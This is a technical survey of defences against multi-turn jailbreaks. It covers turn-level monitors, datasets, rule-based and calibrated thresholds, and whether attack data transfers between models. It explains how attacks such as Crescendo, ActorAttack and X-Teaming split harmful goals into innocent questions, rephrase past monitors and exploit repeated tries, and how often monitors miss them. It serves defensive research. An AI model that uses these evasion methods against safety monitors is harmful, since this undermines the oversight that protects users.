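where Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, qₜ is the user's new message and r̃ₜ is the reply waiting to go out. TurnGate either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal.

The training labels come from a sufficiency test. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if the conversation, including the waiting reply, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is the first turn that passes the test:

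t* = min{ t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }

If no turn passes the test, t* is infinite. The test uses the attacker's goal, but TurnGate receives only the conversation when it runs.

In the conversation about the novel, neither the remark about family loyalty nor the hint about the sister reveals the culprit. The third reply names the culprit, so the closure turn t* is 3. If the assistant instead declines to discuss the last chapter, the conversation has no closure turn, even though the three user messages are the same.

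The hint shows why the exact turn can be hard to determine. A user who has read half the book might need only the second reply. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn can vary with what the attacker already knows and which model applies the test, so they describe their labels as estimates.

### How the researchers built MTID

The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, or MTID, starts from 800 requests in WildJailbreak, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones in each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity. The target was GPT-5.2. For each harmful request, the researchers generated conversations like this:

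1. An attacker called CKA-Agent splits the goal into innocent-looking questions and sends one to the target. It uses tree search, as in MUSE, to decide which line of questions to pursue.
2. A judge applies the sufficiency test to the conversation so far, including the new reply.
3. If the test fails, the attacker asks another question. If the target refused or gave a useless answer, the attacker can return to an earlier point and try something else.
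4. When the test passes, the search stops. The software saves the path from the opening message to that reply and records the last turn as t*.

The researchers saved 20 conversations of at least two turns for each request, or 8,000 in total. They produced another 8,000 from the harmless requests by having the same agent gather information until a judge considered the question fully answered. These benign conversations use the same technical vocabulary as the attacks and are labeled "pass" at every turn.

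A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked whether the information in the harmful conversations was sufficient at t* and insufficient one turn earlier. The researchers resolved any inconsistencies. The paper reports neither how often the two models disagreed nor any human check of the closure turns.

The harmless labels are less reliable because they come from the original request, not from the sufficiency test. One harmless example in the paper starts with the sociology of drug trafficking and ends with gaps in border enforcement. A conversation like that could reveal something useful to a smuggler and still be labeled "pass" at every turn because the original request was harmless.

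Saving only the successful path also leaves out refused questions, which are likewise missing from transcripts taken from the target's side of a Crescendo attack. TurnGate's training data therefore contains few examples of how an attacker behaves after a refusal.

### Rewarding a block at the right time

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer each turn with a single token meaning "pass" or "block". The reward depends on where the turn falls:

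| Turn | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| In a harmless conversation | Reward | Penalty |
| Before the closure turn of an attack | Reward | Penalty, smaller near the closure turn |
| At the closure turn | Penalty | Reward |

The penalty for blocking an attack too early is c(1 − φ), where c is the maximum penalty and φ is the credit for blocking close to the right turn. One version sets φ to t/t*. Blocking the novel conversation at turn 2 instead of 3 would then give a credit of 2/3 and a penalty of c/3. A stricter version squares the fraction, which raises the penalty to 5c/9, and the strictest gives no credit for an early block.

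Training began with supervised fine-tuning on one example per turn, weighting each example by the size of its reward. Reinforcement learning followed, in which each decision also got credit for the rewards later in the same conversation. These are the results on conversations from requests that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks blocked at the closure turn | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
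|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same model, all turns weighted equally | 93.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
| Same model, one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, reads everything | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, reads user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
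| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard missed almost all of the attacks. The attacker had chosen questions that look harmless on their own, and GPT-5.2 had already answered them.

Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20.2 percentage points, from 37.9% to 17.7%. Only 7.1 of those points came from more blocks at the closure turn. The other 13.1 came from more early blocks, so training mainly made the monitor more suspicious of attacks and did less to improve its timing. This is still an improvement, because the monitor passed nearly as many harmless conversations as before. Early blocks do harm only when they stop innocent users whose conversations look like attacks at that point, and the pass rate on harmless conversations measures this harm directly.

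The monitor trained with one label per conversation caught the most attacks but interrupted 39.1% of harmless conversations. Labeling each turn therefore helps mainly by teaching a monitor when not to interrupt. Even TurnGate interrupted one in six harmless conversations, although these all resembled attacks, and ordinary chats should trigger it less often.

The test conversations come from only 60 harmful and 60 harmless requests, with 20 conversations per request, so small differences between monitors may not mean much, but the differences between subjects were large. A monitor trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. Misses on chemistry attacks rose from 11.8% to 41.2% when the monitor was trained on cybersecurity instead of chemistry. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, which seems like an understatement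 because the miss rate more than doubled in both cases.

Monitors trained on one subject also passed more of the harmless conversations in that subject (92.9% for cybersecurity and 97.4% for chemistry) than TurnGate did overall. A service that knows which subjects it needs to protect might do better with a separate monitor for each.

### How much the replies help

It's unclear from the table how much reading the replies helps. GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when it saw only the user's messages, but its prompt was also different. With the full conversation, it had to decide whether the exchange produced harmful content, while with the messages alone it had to decide whether the requests added up to something malicious, which is a better question for this kind of attack.

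TurnGate did much better than either version, but it had also trained on 70% of the requests in MTID. Every trained monitor in the paper, including those in the appendix, reads both the history and the waiting reply, so the paper lacks a comparison with the same small model trained on MTID with the replies removed. In the paper's harmful example, the user's third message openly states the malicious purpose, so a monitor wouldn't need the reply to catch it. The argument that identical messages can have different outcomes is sound, but MTID hasn't yet shown how often that matters.

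### A live attacker

In a harder test, CKA-Agent attacked the target while TurnGate was running. CKA-Agent saw only what TurnGate let through. After a block, it could return to an earlier point, change its approach, and use notes on failed paths in later attempts.

The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with the smallest budget, five attempts per goal, and on just under 68% with the largest, 25 attempts. A prompted monitor that judged the user's intention let through nearly 77% at the 25-attempt budget, and Qwen3Guard did little better than no monitor.

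Repeated attempts alone could explain the increase. If each set of five attempts independently had a 26% chance of success, five sets would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵ ≈ 78% of goals. The measured 68% is lower, probably because some goals were harder than others, so the test doesn't show that the attacker got better at evading TurnGate. Even so, a 68% success rate is bad for a service that lets users start as many conversations as they like.

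### A large collection with one label per conversation

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Zscaler that was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. The harmless half mixes real chats with conversations that resemble attacks in features such as growing complexity, polite follow-ups and unusual length.

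The 48,339 attacks are spread unevenly across types. Of these, 24,392 claim a respectable-sounding purpose, such as academic work or fiction. Only 2,095 split a goal into innocent questions, as the attacks in MTID do, and 253 end by asking the model to rework an innocent discussion into something harmful.

The detector first encodes each message separately, then passes the results to a second network that looks for patterns across the conversation. This saves a lot of computation. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer, while comparing tokens only within each message takes 1.6 million. The second network adds back some of that computation because it can also look up individual words. The saving also reduces coverage, because the detector ignores everything after the first 256 tokens of a message and everything before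 the last 24 messages.

On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. A prompted Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The researchers removed conversations that shared an opening, an ending or a longer stretch of text with the training set. But the benchmark and the training set still draw on several of the same chat collections and contain the same types of synthetic conversations, so the detector had a chance to learn their style and Claude didn't.

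The labels also don't match the detector's input. A training conversation counts as an attack if any reply contains harmful content, but in use the detector judges the conversation without its final reply. In the novel conversation, the label would depend on whether the third reply names the sister, and the detector would never see that reply. It can still do well if most users who get that far succeed. If the target often refuses at the last moment, the detector would have to predict from the user's behavior whether the attack will succeed.

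### Rules instead of training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, replaced the trained classifier with explicit rules. Their software looks for 15 kinds of facts in a conversation, such as whether the user has a harmful objective, asks the assistant to continue, or gets a reply with concrete steps. Ten rules then say which combinations should raise an alarm. Adapted to the novel, one of them would be

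F( asks for the ending ∧ X( asks to continue ∧ reply gives specifics ∧ reply is not a refusal ) )

where F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". A user who asks for the ending, gets nowhere and then says "go on" triggers the alarm only if the assistant goes on. Every rule requires something from the assistant's side, so a malicious question alone is never enough. The software can hold back a reply while it checks, and each alarm identifies the rule and the text that set it off.

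SpecGuard has no trained parameters, but the researchers used conversations from MTID's training set and two other collections to hand-write and check the text patterns that detect the 15 facts. It runs in about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

SpecGuard caught 98.4% of violations in the Chinese version of SafeDialBench and 96.9% in the English version, with false alarm rates of 2.8% and 10.7%. On SafeMTData it caught 90.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations. This is odd because SafeMTData replaces the first harmful reply in each attack with a refusal, so most of SpecGuard's alarms must have come from earlier replies, which the dataset's makers had not counted as harmful. The rules may be good at spotting an attack early, or the patterns may be reacting to sensitive subjects.

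All of these conversations were recordings. A live attacker could rephrase messages to avoid the text patterns, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them.

### Human labels and warnings

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes STREAM, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor. Human annotators labeled every turn of 2,177 conversations, taken from attacks such as ActorAttack on GPT-4 series models. For each turn that showed an intent to attack, they chose from 37 categories of harm and rated the severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to match the labels, and the researchers trained STREAM on the labeled conversations and reasoning.

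The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start. Someone who knows that the user wants the novel's ending may see an attack in the opening question about themes, while MTID would label that turn "pass". Labels made with this knowledge can teach a monitor to catch attacks early, but the monitor isn't given the goal and may learn to flag ordinary questions too.

STREAM doesn't block anything. It adds a warning to the user's message, and the target decides what to do with it. These are the attack success rates:

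| Target | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 with STREAM | 18% | 14% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 66% | 100% |
| o4-mini with STREAM | 48% | 30% | 86% |

The same monitor helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini, which suggests that a warning's benefit depends on how the target model responds to it. The monitor had little effect on X-Teaming, an attack that rewrites its messages when the target resists. The paper doesn't measure false refusals, but GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, so some harmless questions probably triggered warnings too.

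### Keeping the conversation in a safe region

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) uses a barrier function, an idea from control theory. A barrier function assigns each state of a system a number whose sign shows whether the state is safe. If the system starts in a safe state and a controller rejects every step that would lead to an unsafe one, the system stays safe.

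Here the state is a numerical summary of the conversation, and a neural network learns the barrier function. The monitor filters out messages the network predicts would push the conversation into the unsafe region. For the novel, it might allow the question about characters but reject the one about the last chapter because of the hint before it. The guarantee depends on those predictions being right.

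According to Miah and colleagues, the training conversations came from four multi-turn attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model. The model's age matters more for this monitor than for one that reads the finished reply, because this monitor has to anticipate how the conversation will develop.

### Doing without training data

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, prompt a language model for three judgments. It rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5, decides whether the conversation as a whole looks malicious, and decides whether the assistant's reply could help an attacker. The last of these comes after the user has received the reply, so it affects only the next turn. The score for a turn is

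F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αh² + βe²)

where R is the rating of the current message. The terms h and e come from the previous turn. Each is a positive constant if the history or the reply, respectively, looked dangerous, and 0 if it didn't. α and β set their weights. Earlier turns count most when the current message looks innocent, and not at all when R is already 5.

Suppose the question about the novel's last chapter gets a score of 3. By itself, that leads to an answer with extra safety instructions. If the previous turn's hint makes the square root equal 2, the score becomes 3 + ½ · 2 = 4, and the assistant refuses because the limit is 3.5. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. It also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen for three turns.

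THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench from 86.7% to 1.6% with Llama-3-8B as the target, and from 100% to 4.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the check on the assistant's replies raised the rate on Llama-3-8B to 17.1%. This result is better evidence than TurnGate's that replies carry useful information, although removing the check also removes one of the ways the score can rise. Without the permanent refusal, the rate was 5.2%.

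False refusals on XSTest rose by only 2.8 points on each model, but XSTest uses single prompts, so it can't measure the harm of refusing the rest of a conversation. A user who triggers a false alarm in the second message loses the rest of the conversation, while an attacker can open a new chat. THRD also adds about 15 to 22 seconds per turn, which few users would put up with.

### What a block changes

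A monitor avoids one of the problems with training the target. The target's weights stay the same, so it answers any given conversation history as it did when the developer collected the data. Let d(xᵢ) be the probability that the monitor passes turn i. The probability that a particular conversation gets through t turns without a block is

∏ᵢ A(qᵢ | g, Hᵢ₋₁) · M(rᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ) · d(xᵢ)

The attacker's term A and the target's term M are the same as in the training data. So until the first block, the monitor reads the kind of conversation it was trained on, as long as the developer doesn't update the target and the attackers are the same.

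After a block, the attacker reads a refusal that the target didn't write and chooses the next message based on it. Suppose that 90% of attackers try to get a novel's ending by talking about the characters and 10% by asking reading-group questions, and that the assistant always gives in unless the monitor blocks the conversation. The monitor has seen many character conversations and blocks 95% of such attacks, but it blocks only 20% of the reading-group ones. On the first attempt, 12.5% of attackers succeed. If every blocked attacker then switches to the other approach, about 81% succeed within two attempts. If blocked attackers instead chose again at random from the original mix, about 23% would.

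In this example, the monitor's accuracy on recorded attacks hasn't changed, but attackers have responded to its blocks by switching to the approach that was rare in its training data. TurnGate's reinforcement learning doesn't prepare the monitor for this switch because it uses saved conversations, in which nobody responds to the monitor's decisions, and treats a block as the end of the conversation.

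The remedy is to run the attacker against the target and the monitor together, then add the new conversations to the monitor's training set. Graph-COM's public code release, *TurnGate*, already includes software for attacking a monitored target, although the researchers used it for testing rather than another round of training. The new conversations would show what attackers try after being blocked, and the developer could collect them without changing the target.

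*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) puts the monitor in the conversation during training. A simulated user has a harmless or malicious goal that is hidden from the monitor. The monitor reads each message and gives the assistant private instructions on how to respond. The assistant's weights stay frozen, but its replies change with the instructions, and the simulated user reacts to those replies. This lets the monitor learn from the effects of its instructions, at least for the responses that the simulated user produces.

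## Setting a monitor's threshold from attack conversations

Training a monitor like TurnGate takes thousands of labeled conversations. A developer who has only 60 can still use them to choose the score at which an existing monitor ends a conversation. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a way to set this score that guarantees the monitor will stop at least a chosen share of future attacks in time, if those attacks resemble the recorded ones.

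### The stopping rule

After each turn, the monitor scores the conversation, including the reply waiting to go out. A low score means that an attack looks likely. In the simplest version, the score is −log p, where p is the probability of an attack according to a ready-made classifier. With sₜ for the score at turn t and λ for the threshold, the monitor withholds the waiting reply and ends the conversation at the first turn where

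sₜ ≤ λ

Suppose the classifier puts the probability at 2% for the novel assistant's answer about themes, 7% for the hint about the sister and 50% for the reply that names her as the culprit. The scores are then 3.9, 2.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 1, the monitor withholds the third reply and the ending stays secret. With a threshold of 3, it withholds the hint too, which also protects the ending but would interrupt many innocent readers. With a threshold of 0.5, it lets all three replies through and the ending is revealed.

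Let mᵢ be the lowest score in attack i up to and including the first harmful reply. The monitor therefore stops the attack in time if and only if mᵢ ≤ λ.

### Calibrating on 60 attacks

The developer picks a target share γ and takes the lowest λ for which

Σᵢ 1[mᵢ ≤ λ] ≥ (n + 1)γ

where n is the number of recorded attacks, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the right-hand side is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of the 60 in time. The developer sorts the 60 values of mᵢ from lowest to highest and uses the 55th.

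The 61 is the 60 recorded attacks plus the next one. If the next attack is drawn in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 61 places in the sorted list. The monitor stops it in time if it lands in one of the first 55 places, so the probability of stopping it is 55/61, or 90.2%. A threshold that stopped 54 of the 60 recorded attacks would catch exactly 90% of the sample but only 54/61, or 88.5%, of future attacks.

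Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the guarantee holds for any classifier. Even a monitor with random scores would meet the target, by ending nearly every conversation. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless conversations, so the developer has to measure false refusals separately.

Small samples also limit what a developer can guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies the same kind of calibration to the tools that language models use, notes that n cases can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1). A 90% target therefore needs at least nine attacks, and a 99% target needs 99. With fewer attacks, the only threshold that satisfies the formula is one that ends every conversation before the first reply.

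The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of attacks that the developer might have collected, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, so a threshold set from one particular set of 60 can fall short of it. If the attacks are independent and no two have the same score, the true share of attacks that the monitor stops follows a beta distribution with parameters 55 and 6. This share is below 90% for about 44% of developers who follow this procedure, and below 85% for about 10%.

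*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests the same single-threshold rule with two guarantees, one that holds on average and one that holds with a confidence level the developer chooses. A developer who wants more certainty can use the second. To be 95% sure of stopping at least 90% of attacks, a developer with 60 attack conversations would need a threshold that stops 59 of them.

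Schirmer and colleagues mostly use the rule to limit false alarms instead, so they calibrate on safe conversations. On Anthropic's 2022 red-team transcripts, with scores from Llama Guard, false alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but the monitor flagged fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. They label whole conversations, so an alarm counts as a success even if it comes after the harmful reply.

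### Where Conf-Guard's conversations come from

Zhang and colleagues generated most of their attacks with an attacker model that received one of 13 strategies, including Crescendo and ActorAttack, and one of ten topics, such as sports or health. GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5 in one dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. The target had a default version and a compliant version. The compliant version was instructed to give in on the last turn of an attack, which yields more harmful replies for calibration.

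The attacker labeled its own messages, and the target labeled its own replies. Three people checked a tenth of the attack conversations from the compliant versions and agreed with these labels 95.5% of the time.

MHJ contains human-written attacks without model replies, so the researchers replayed its user messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The calibration sets contained 416 attacks for each generated dataset and fewer than 180 for each human-written one. In a separate test on the compliant Gemini data, the researchers calibrated on 15, 30, 45 or 60 attacks. The guarantee held each time, and the results with 60 were close to those with all 416.

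The full score combines the classifier's score with a second part that measures how far the waiting reply is from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations. Unusual replies get lower scores. The researchers also tried stopping when either part crossed its own threshold, or only when both did. If both must cross, each part has to be calibrated to catch 95% of attacks to meet an overall target of 90%, because each can miss a different 5%.

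For each dataset, they used separate validation data to select the best combination of classifier and stopping rule. These are the shares of attacks that the selected version let through when it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations:

| Who wrote the attacks | Target | Compliant version | Default version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 10.1% |
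| People (MHJ) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 19.8% |

Stopping the same share of attacks can therefore require very different false refusal rates. On the compliant GPT data, a developer could stop 90% of attacks with less than 1% false refusals. On the human-written attacks with a compliant target, the selected version still let through 19.1% of attacks at a false refusal rate of 15%, so stopping 90% would require an even higher rate. A developer who calibrated only on generated attacks would not see this difference.

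### Why people's attacks may look harder than they are

The gap in the table doesn't prove that human-written attacks are harder to detect, because the harmless conversations differ too. In the generated datasets, a model wrote them after being told to ask clear questions about a topic, but it wasn't told to make them resemble attacks. In the human-written datasets, they are real chats from WildChat, a public collection. If a classifier rates real chats as more suspicious, the threshold has to be more lenient to keep false refusals at 5%, and more attacks get through regardless of who wrote them.

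The target model also differs. The human-written messages are replays, so some respond to text that Gemini never produced. The human-written test sets are small, with 89 attacks on the compliant version and 86 on the default one.

Other differences probably make the human-written results look better than they should. WildChat's replies come from ChatGPT, while the replies to the attacks come from Gemini. The second part of the score measures distance from harmless replies, so it could be measuring Gemini's style. With the compliant target, adding this part to the selected classifier, WildGuard, cut the share of attacks let through from 62.9% to 47.2%, but some of that improvement may come from differences in style rather than harm.

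The 19.8% for the default version makes the monitor look more effective than it is, because only about 51% of the replayed attacks worked on that target even when the monitor stopped almost nothing. The monitor let through roughly 39% of the attacks that would have succeeded, which is much closer to the 47.2% for the compliant version.

The datasets also differ in how much a monitor gains from reading the waiting reply. With WildGuard as the classifier and 5% false refusals, reading the reply lowered the share of successful human-written attacks on the compliant target from 58.4% to 47.2%. On the generated attacks, the monitor did slightly better without the reply, and much better without it when the target was the default Gemini. The attacker model's instructions required an outright attack in its last message, so the messages may have revealed the attack without the reply. Gemini's style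 could again explain part of the gain on the human-written attacks.

### When future attacks differ from the recorded ones

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the recorded attacks and the next one are equally likely to appear in any order. The turns within a conversation can still depend on one another, so the assumption allows closed-loop attacks. It would hold if the publisher drew 60 testers at random from a pool and the next attacker came from the same pool, but real attackers come from elsewhere.

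To test what happens when the assumption fails, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten of the 13 strategies and tested on the other three: ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door. The monitor still met its target in most cases but fell short in others, including some tests with Llama Prompt Guard 2. This is encouraging, but the change in strategies was fairly mild, since the same attacker model carried out all 13 against the same target model on the same ten topics.

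According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the share of attacks stopped can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If a fifth of future attacks are of a new kind that the monitor always misses, the distance is at most 0.2, and the share stopped falls from 90% to 72%. But the distance is impractical to estimate, and for a completely new kind of attack it can be close to 1, which makes the limit useless.

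A new target assistant can make the assumption false even if the attackers stay the same. Suppose last year's assistant always leaked the ending by naming the sister, while the new one leaks it by describing "someone who grew up in the same house". If the classifier gives the second wording a high score for harmlessness, the leak passes the old threshold. The developer can recalibrate the threshold without retraining the monitor, but needs new attacks on the new assistant to do so.

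Conf-Guard's guarantee counts an attack that fails on its own as a success for the monitor. If the assistant already resists 95% of attacks, a monitor that never stops any of them meets a 90% target. For a useful guarantee, the developer should calibrate only on attacks that succeeded, so that the 90% refers to attacks that would otherwise have worked. Successful attacks are hard to collect if the new assistant is robust. At a success rate of 1.4% per try, collecting 60 takes about 4,300 rollouts. A compliant stand-in produces 60 in far fewer rollouts, but its conversations don't come from the same distribution as the ones the monitor will face, so the guarantee no longer applies.

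A developer could instead watch for signs that the calibration is out of date. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack source as one method applied to one target, so an old method aimed at a new model counts as a new source. The paper's detector compares the target's internal activations on incoming attacks with those from each known source, and raises an alarm if no single known source explains the recent attacks.

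They tested it on streams of 1,000 attack prompts in which the source changed halfway through. A version that uses only the last 12 prompts detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source, while one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The missed switches tended to involve sources that resembled a known one, for which the old threshold may still be adequate. However, the streams contained only attacks, so a real service would first have to separate attacks from other user messages.

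### Attackers who respond to the threshold

Some attackers will change their wording to evade the monitor, which can make its score much less reliable. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier that sorted prompts into one safe and 13 risky categories was right on 78.5% of plain prompts and 59.1% of versions rewritten to evade safeguards.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) deals with this by calibrating on the worst of several changes that people might make. For the novel, the publisher could produce four variations of each of the 60 attacks, such as one in which the user poses as a reading-group host and one in which the user claims to be an editor. For each attack, it would use the highest mᵢ among the five versions. An attack would count as stopped in time only if the threshold stopped all five versions in time.

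The 90% guarantee then covers an attacker who picks whichever of the five variations works best. It doesn't cover a sixth unless it closely resembles one of them. The original method also assumes that a change in wording doesn't change the correct label, which is reasonable for a loan application but not for a conversation. The assistant may answer the reading-group host differently, so the publisher has to run each variation against the assistant and label the new replies, which means 300 conversations instead of 60.

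### Repeated tries

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only one conversation, and a blocked user can start another. If each try independently succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 65% after ten tries and more than 90% after 22. TurnGate's live test showed the same problem.

To keep the chance that at least one of ten tries gets through at 10%, the monitor can let through only about 1% of single tries. Certifying that rate takes at least 95 recorded attacks, and with exactly 95, the threshold must stop all of them. The most innocent-looking attack in the set then determines the threshold, and therefore the false refusal rate, for all users.

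*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty. Differences in difficulty would lower the ten-try figure, and an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt could raise it.

The developer could also calibrate on whole campaigns, each made up of ten tries by the same attacker. A campaign would count as stopped only if the monitor blocked every try that would have succeeded. Sixty campaigns take 600 conversations, still far fewer than MTID's 16,000. But the attacker in a saved campaign wasn't facing the monitor, and blocks would have changed the later tries. Limiting how many conversations a user can start after a block would help too, at least against attackers who can't easily open new accounts.

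## Whether data from one target model helps to defend another

Robust models yield few successful attacks, so a developer with a new model will want to reuse what an older or weaker one produced. Suppose the novel's publisher has hundreds of attack conversations with assistant A and is about to replace it with assistant B. Researchers use the word "transfer" for several kinds of reuse, and each depends on a different similarity between the two models:

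| What the publisher reuses | What has to be true of B |
|---|---|
| The attackers' messages | B gives in to the same messages |
| The conversations, as training data | B makes mistakes that A's mistakes can teach it to avoid |
| A monitor trained on A's conversations | B's leaks read like A's |
| A detector that reads A's internal activations | B represents attacks internally in a way that matches A |

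Evidence for one of these is little help in judging the others. A monitor could protect B even if none of the old messages succeed against B.

### Sending the same messages to another model

The most systematic study covers only single messages. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent 10,329 attack prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They collected ten replies to each prompt and scored each from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten.

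They also measured how similar the models are. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest internal activations. Two models are similar if these sets of 100 are mostly the same in both.

An attack's strength against one model better predicted its success against another when the two models were similar. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Defenders therefore have good reason to expect old attacks to work on a similar model, and they can't assume that a dissimilar model is safe from them.

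The researchers then made models more similar on purpose, by training one to imitate another's replies to harmless instructions. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. A developer could build a better stand-in target the same way, by taking a model that is easy to attack and training it on the defended model's ordinary replies. It is unknown whether this would help with attacks that span whole conversations.

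Multi-turn attacks can also transfer well. *ICON* (2026) describes one such attack and reports sending prompts that had worked on one model to others unchanged. Prompts from attacks on Claude 4.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 92.3% against Llama-4, while those from attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 67.9% of the time against Qwen-max. These rates cover only prompts that had already worked once, which favors strong prompts. *ICON* attributes the transfer to a weakness, shared by many models, to context that sounds authoritative. An attacker can write such context without using the target's replies, so these prompts probably depend less on the replies than Crescendo's do.

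### Moving the attacker instead of its messages

An attacker trained against one model can also write new messages to attack another. The attacker in *MJ* (2026) was trained against GPT-OSS-20B, then succeeded on about 98% of requests against both GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no further training. A developer can therefore use an attacker trained against an old model to generate on-policy conversations with a new one.

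Data from one target model seems to help defend another if the first model was hard to attack. In *TROJail* (2025), attackers trained against the two more robust targets succeeded on average 82.2% and 84.6% of the time against the other models, compared with 72.9% and 55.9% for attackers trained against the two easier targets. *PsychJail* (2026) reports the same pattern and concludes that a harder target forces the attacker to learn more general methods of persuasion.

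Part of this pattern arises because an attacker trained against a robust model is tested on the remaining models, which are easier on average. Suppose there are two hard targets, which every attacker beats 60% of the time, and two easy ones, which every attacker beats 90% of the time. An attacker trained on a hard target then averages 80% on the other three, and one trained on an easy target averages 70%, although all the attackers are equally good. The gap in *TROJail* is about 19 points, compared with 10 in this example, so there may well be a real effect, but it is probably smaller than 19 points.

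Attack methods also rank differently between targets. When He and colleagues ran existing attacks once per HarmBench request, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% against gpt-oss-20b. ActorAttack's rates were 34.6% and 40.9%. A developer who ran both attacks on Qwen and kept the successes would have about two Crescendo conversations for every ActorAttack one. The better ratio for defending gpt-oss-20b would be closer to one Crescendo conversation for every four ActorAttack ones.

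### Training one model on another's conversations

Researchers routinely train a model on conversations with other models. The conversations in XGuard-Train came from three models that stood in for the target, and Lu and colleagues used harmful replies from deepseek-chat to train Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Such data usually make the trained model harder to attack.

This shows that data from another model are better than none. Measuring how much less they help than the defended model's own data would require a control group in which the same model is trained on an equal number of its own conversations, with the same goals and the same attacker. The comparisons between SafeMTData, MUSE-D and the newer datasets don't provide this control, because those datasets also differ in their attacks, size and corrected replies.

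Miah and colleagues argue that existing multi-turn defenses largely depend on new attacks resembling those in their training data. If so, borrowed conversations should help to the extent that attackers approach both models the same way. Suppose assistant A leaks the ending mostly when users ask about the sister, and B mostly when they ask for reading-group questions. Training B on A's conversations would usefully make it more careful about the sister, but would do little about its main weakness. The mismatch seems to get worse in longer conversations, because the probability ratio between the two targets shrinks with every reply that B would have been less likely to write.

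Bartolo and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for question answering in *Beat the AI*. They had people write questions about short passages until they found ones that a model answered wrongly. They collected an equal number of these questions with each of three models, from the fairly weak BiDAF to the much stronger RoBERTa. Then they trained RoBERTa on each set separately and tested it on questions that it couldn't answer after ordinary training. It scored 39.9 out of 100 after training on the questions written to fool BiDAF and 41.0 after training on those written to fool RoBERTa itself.

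The loss is very small, which suggests that a weak stand-in can produce useful data for a strong model. The loss could be much larger for attack conversations, because they depend on the old model's replies. Each example here is a single question about a passage, and the right answer is the same whichever model reads it.

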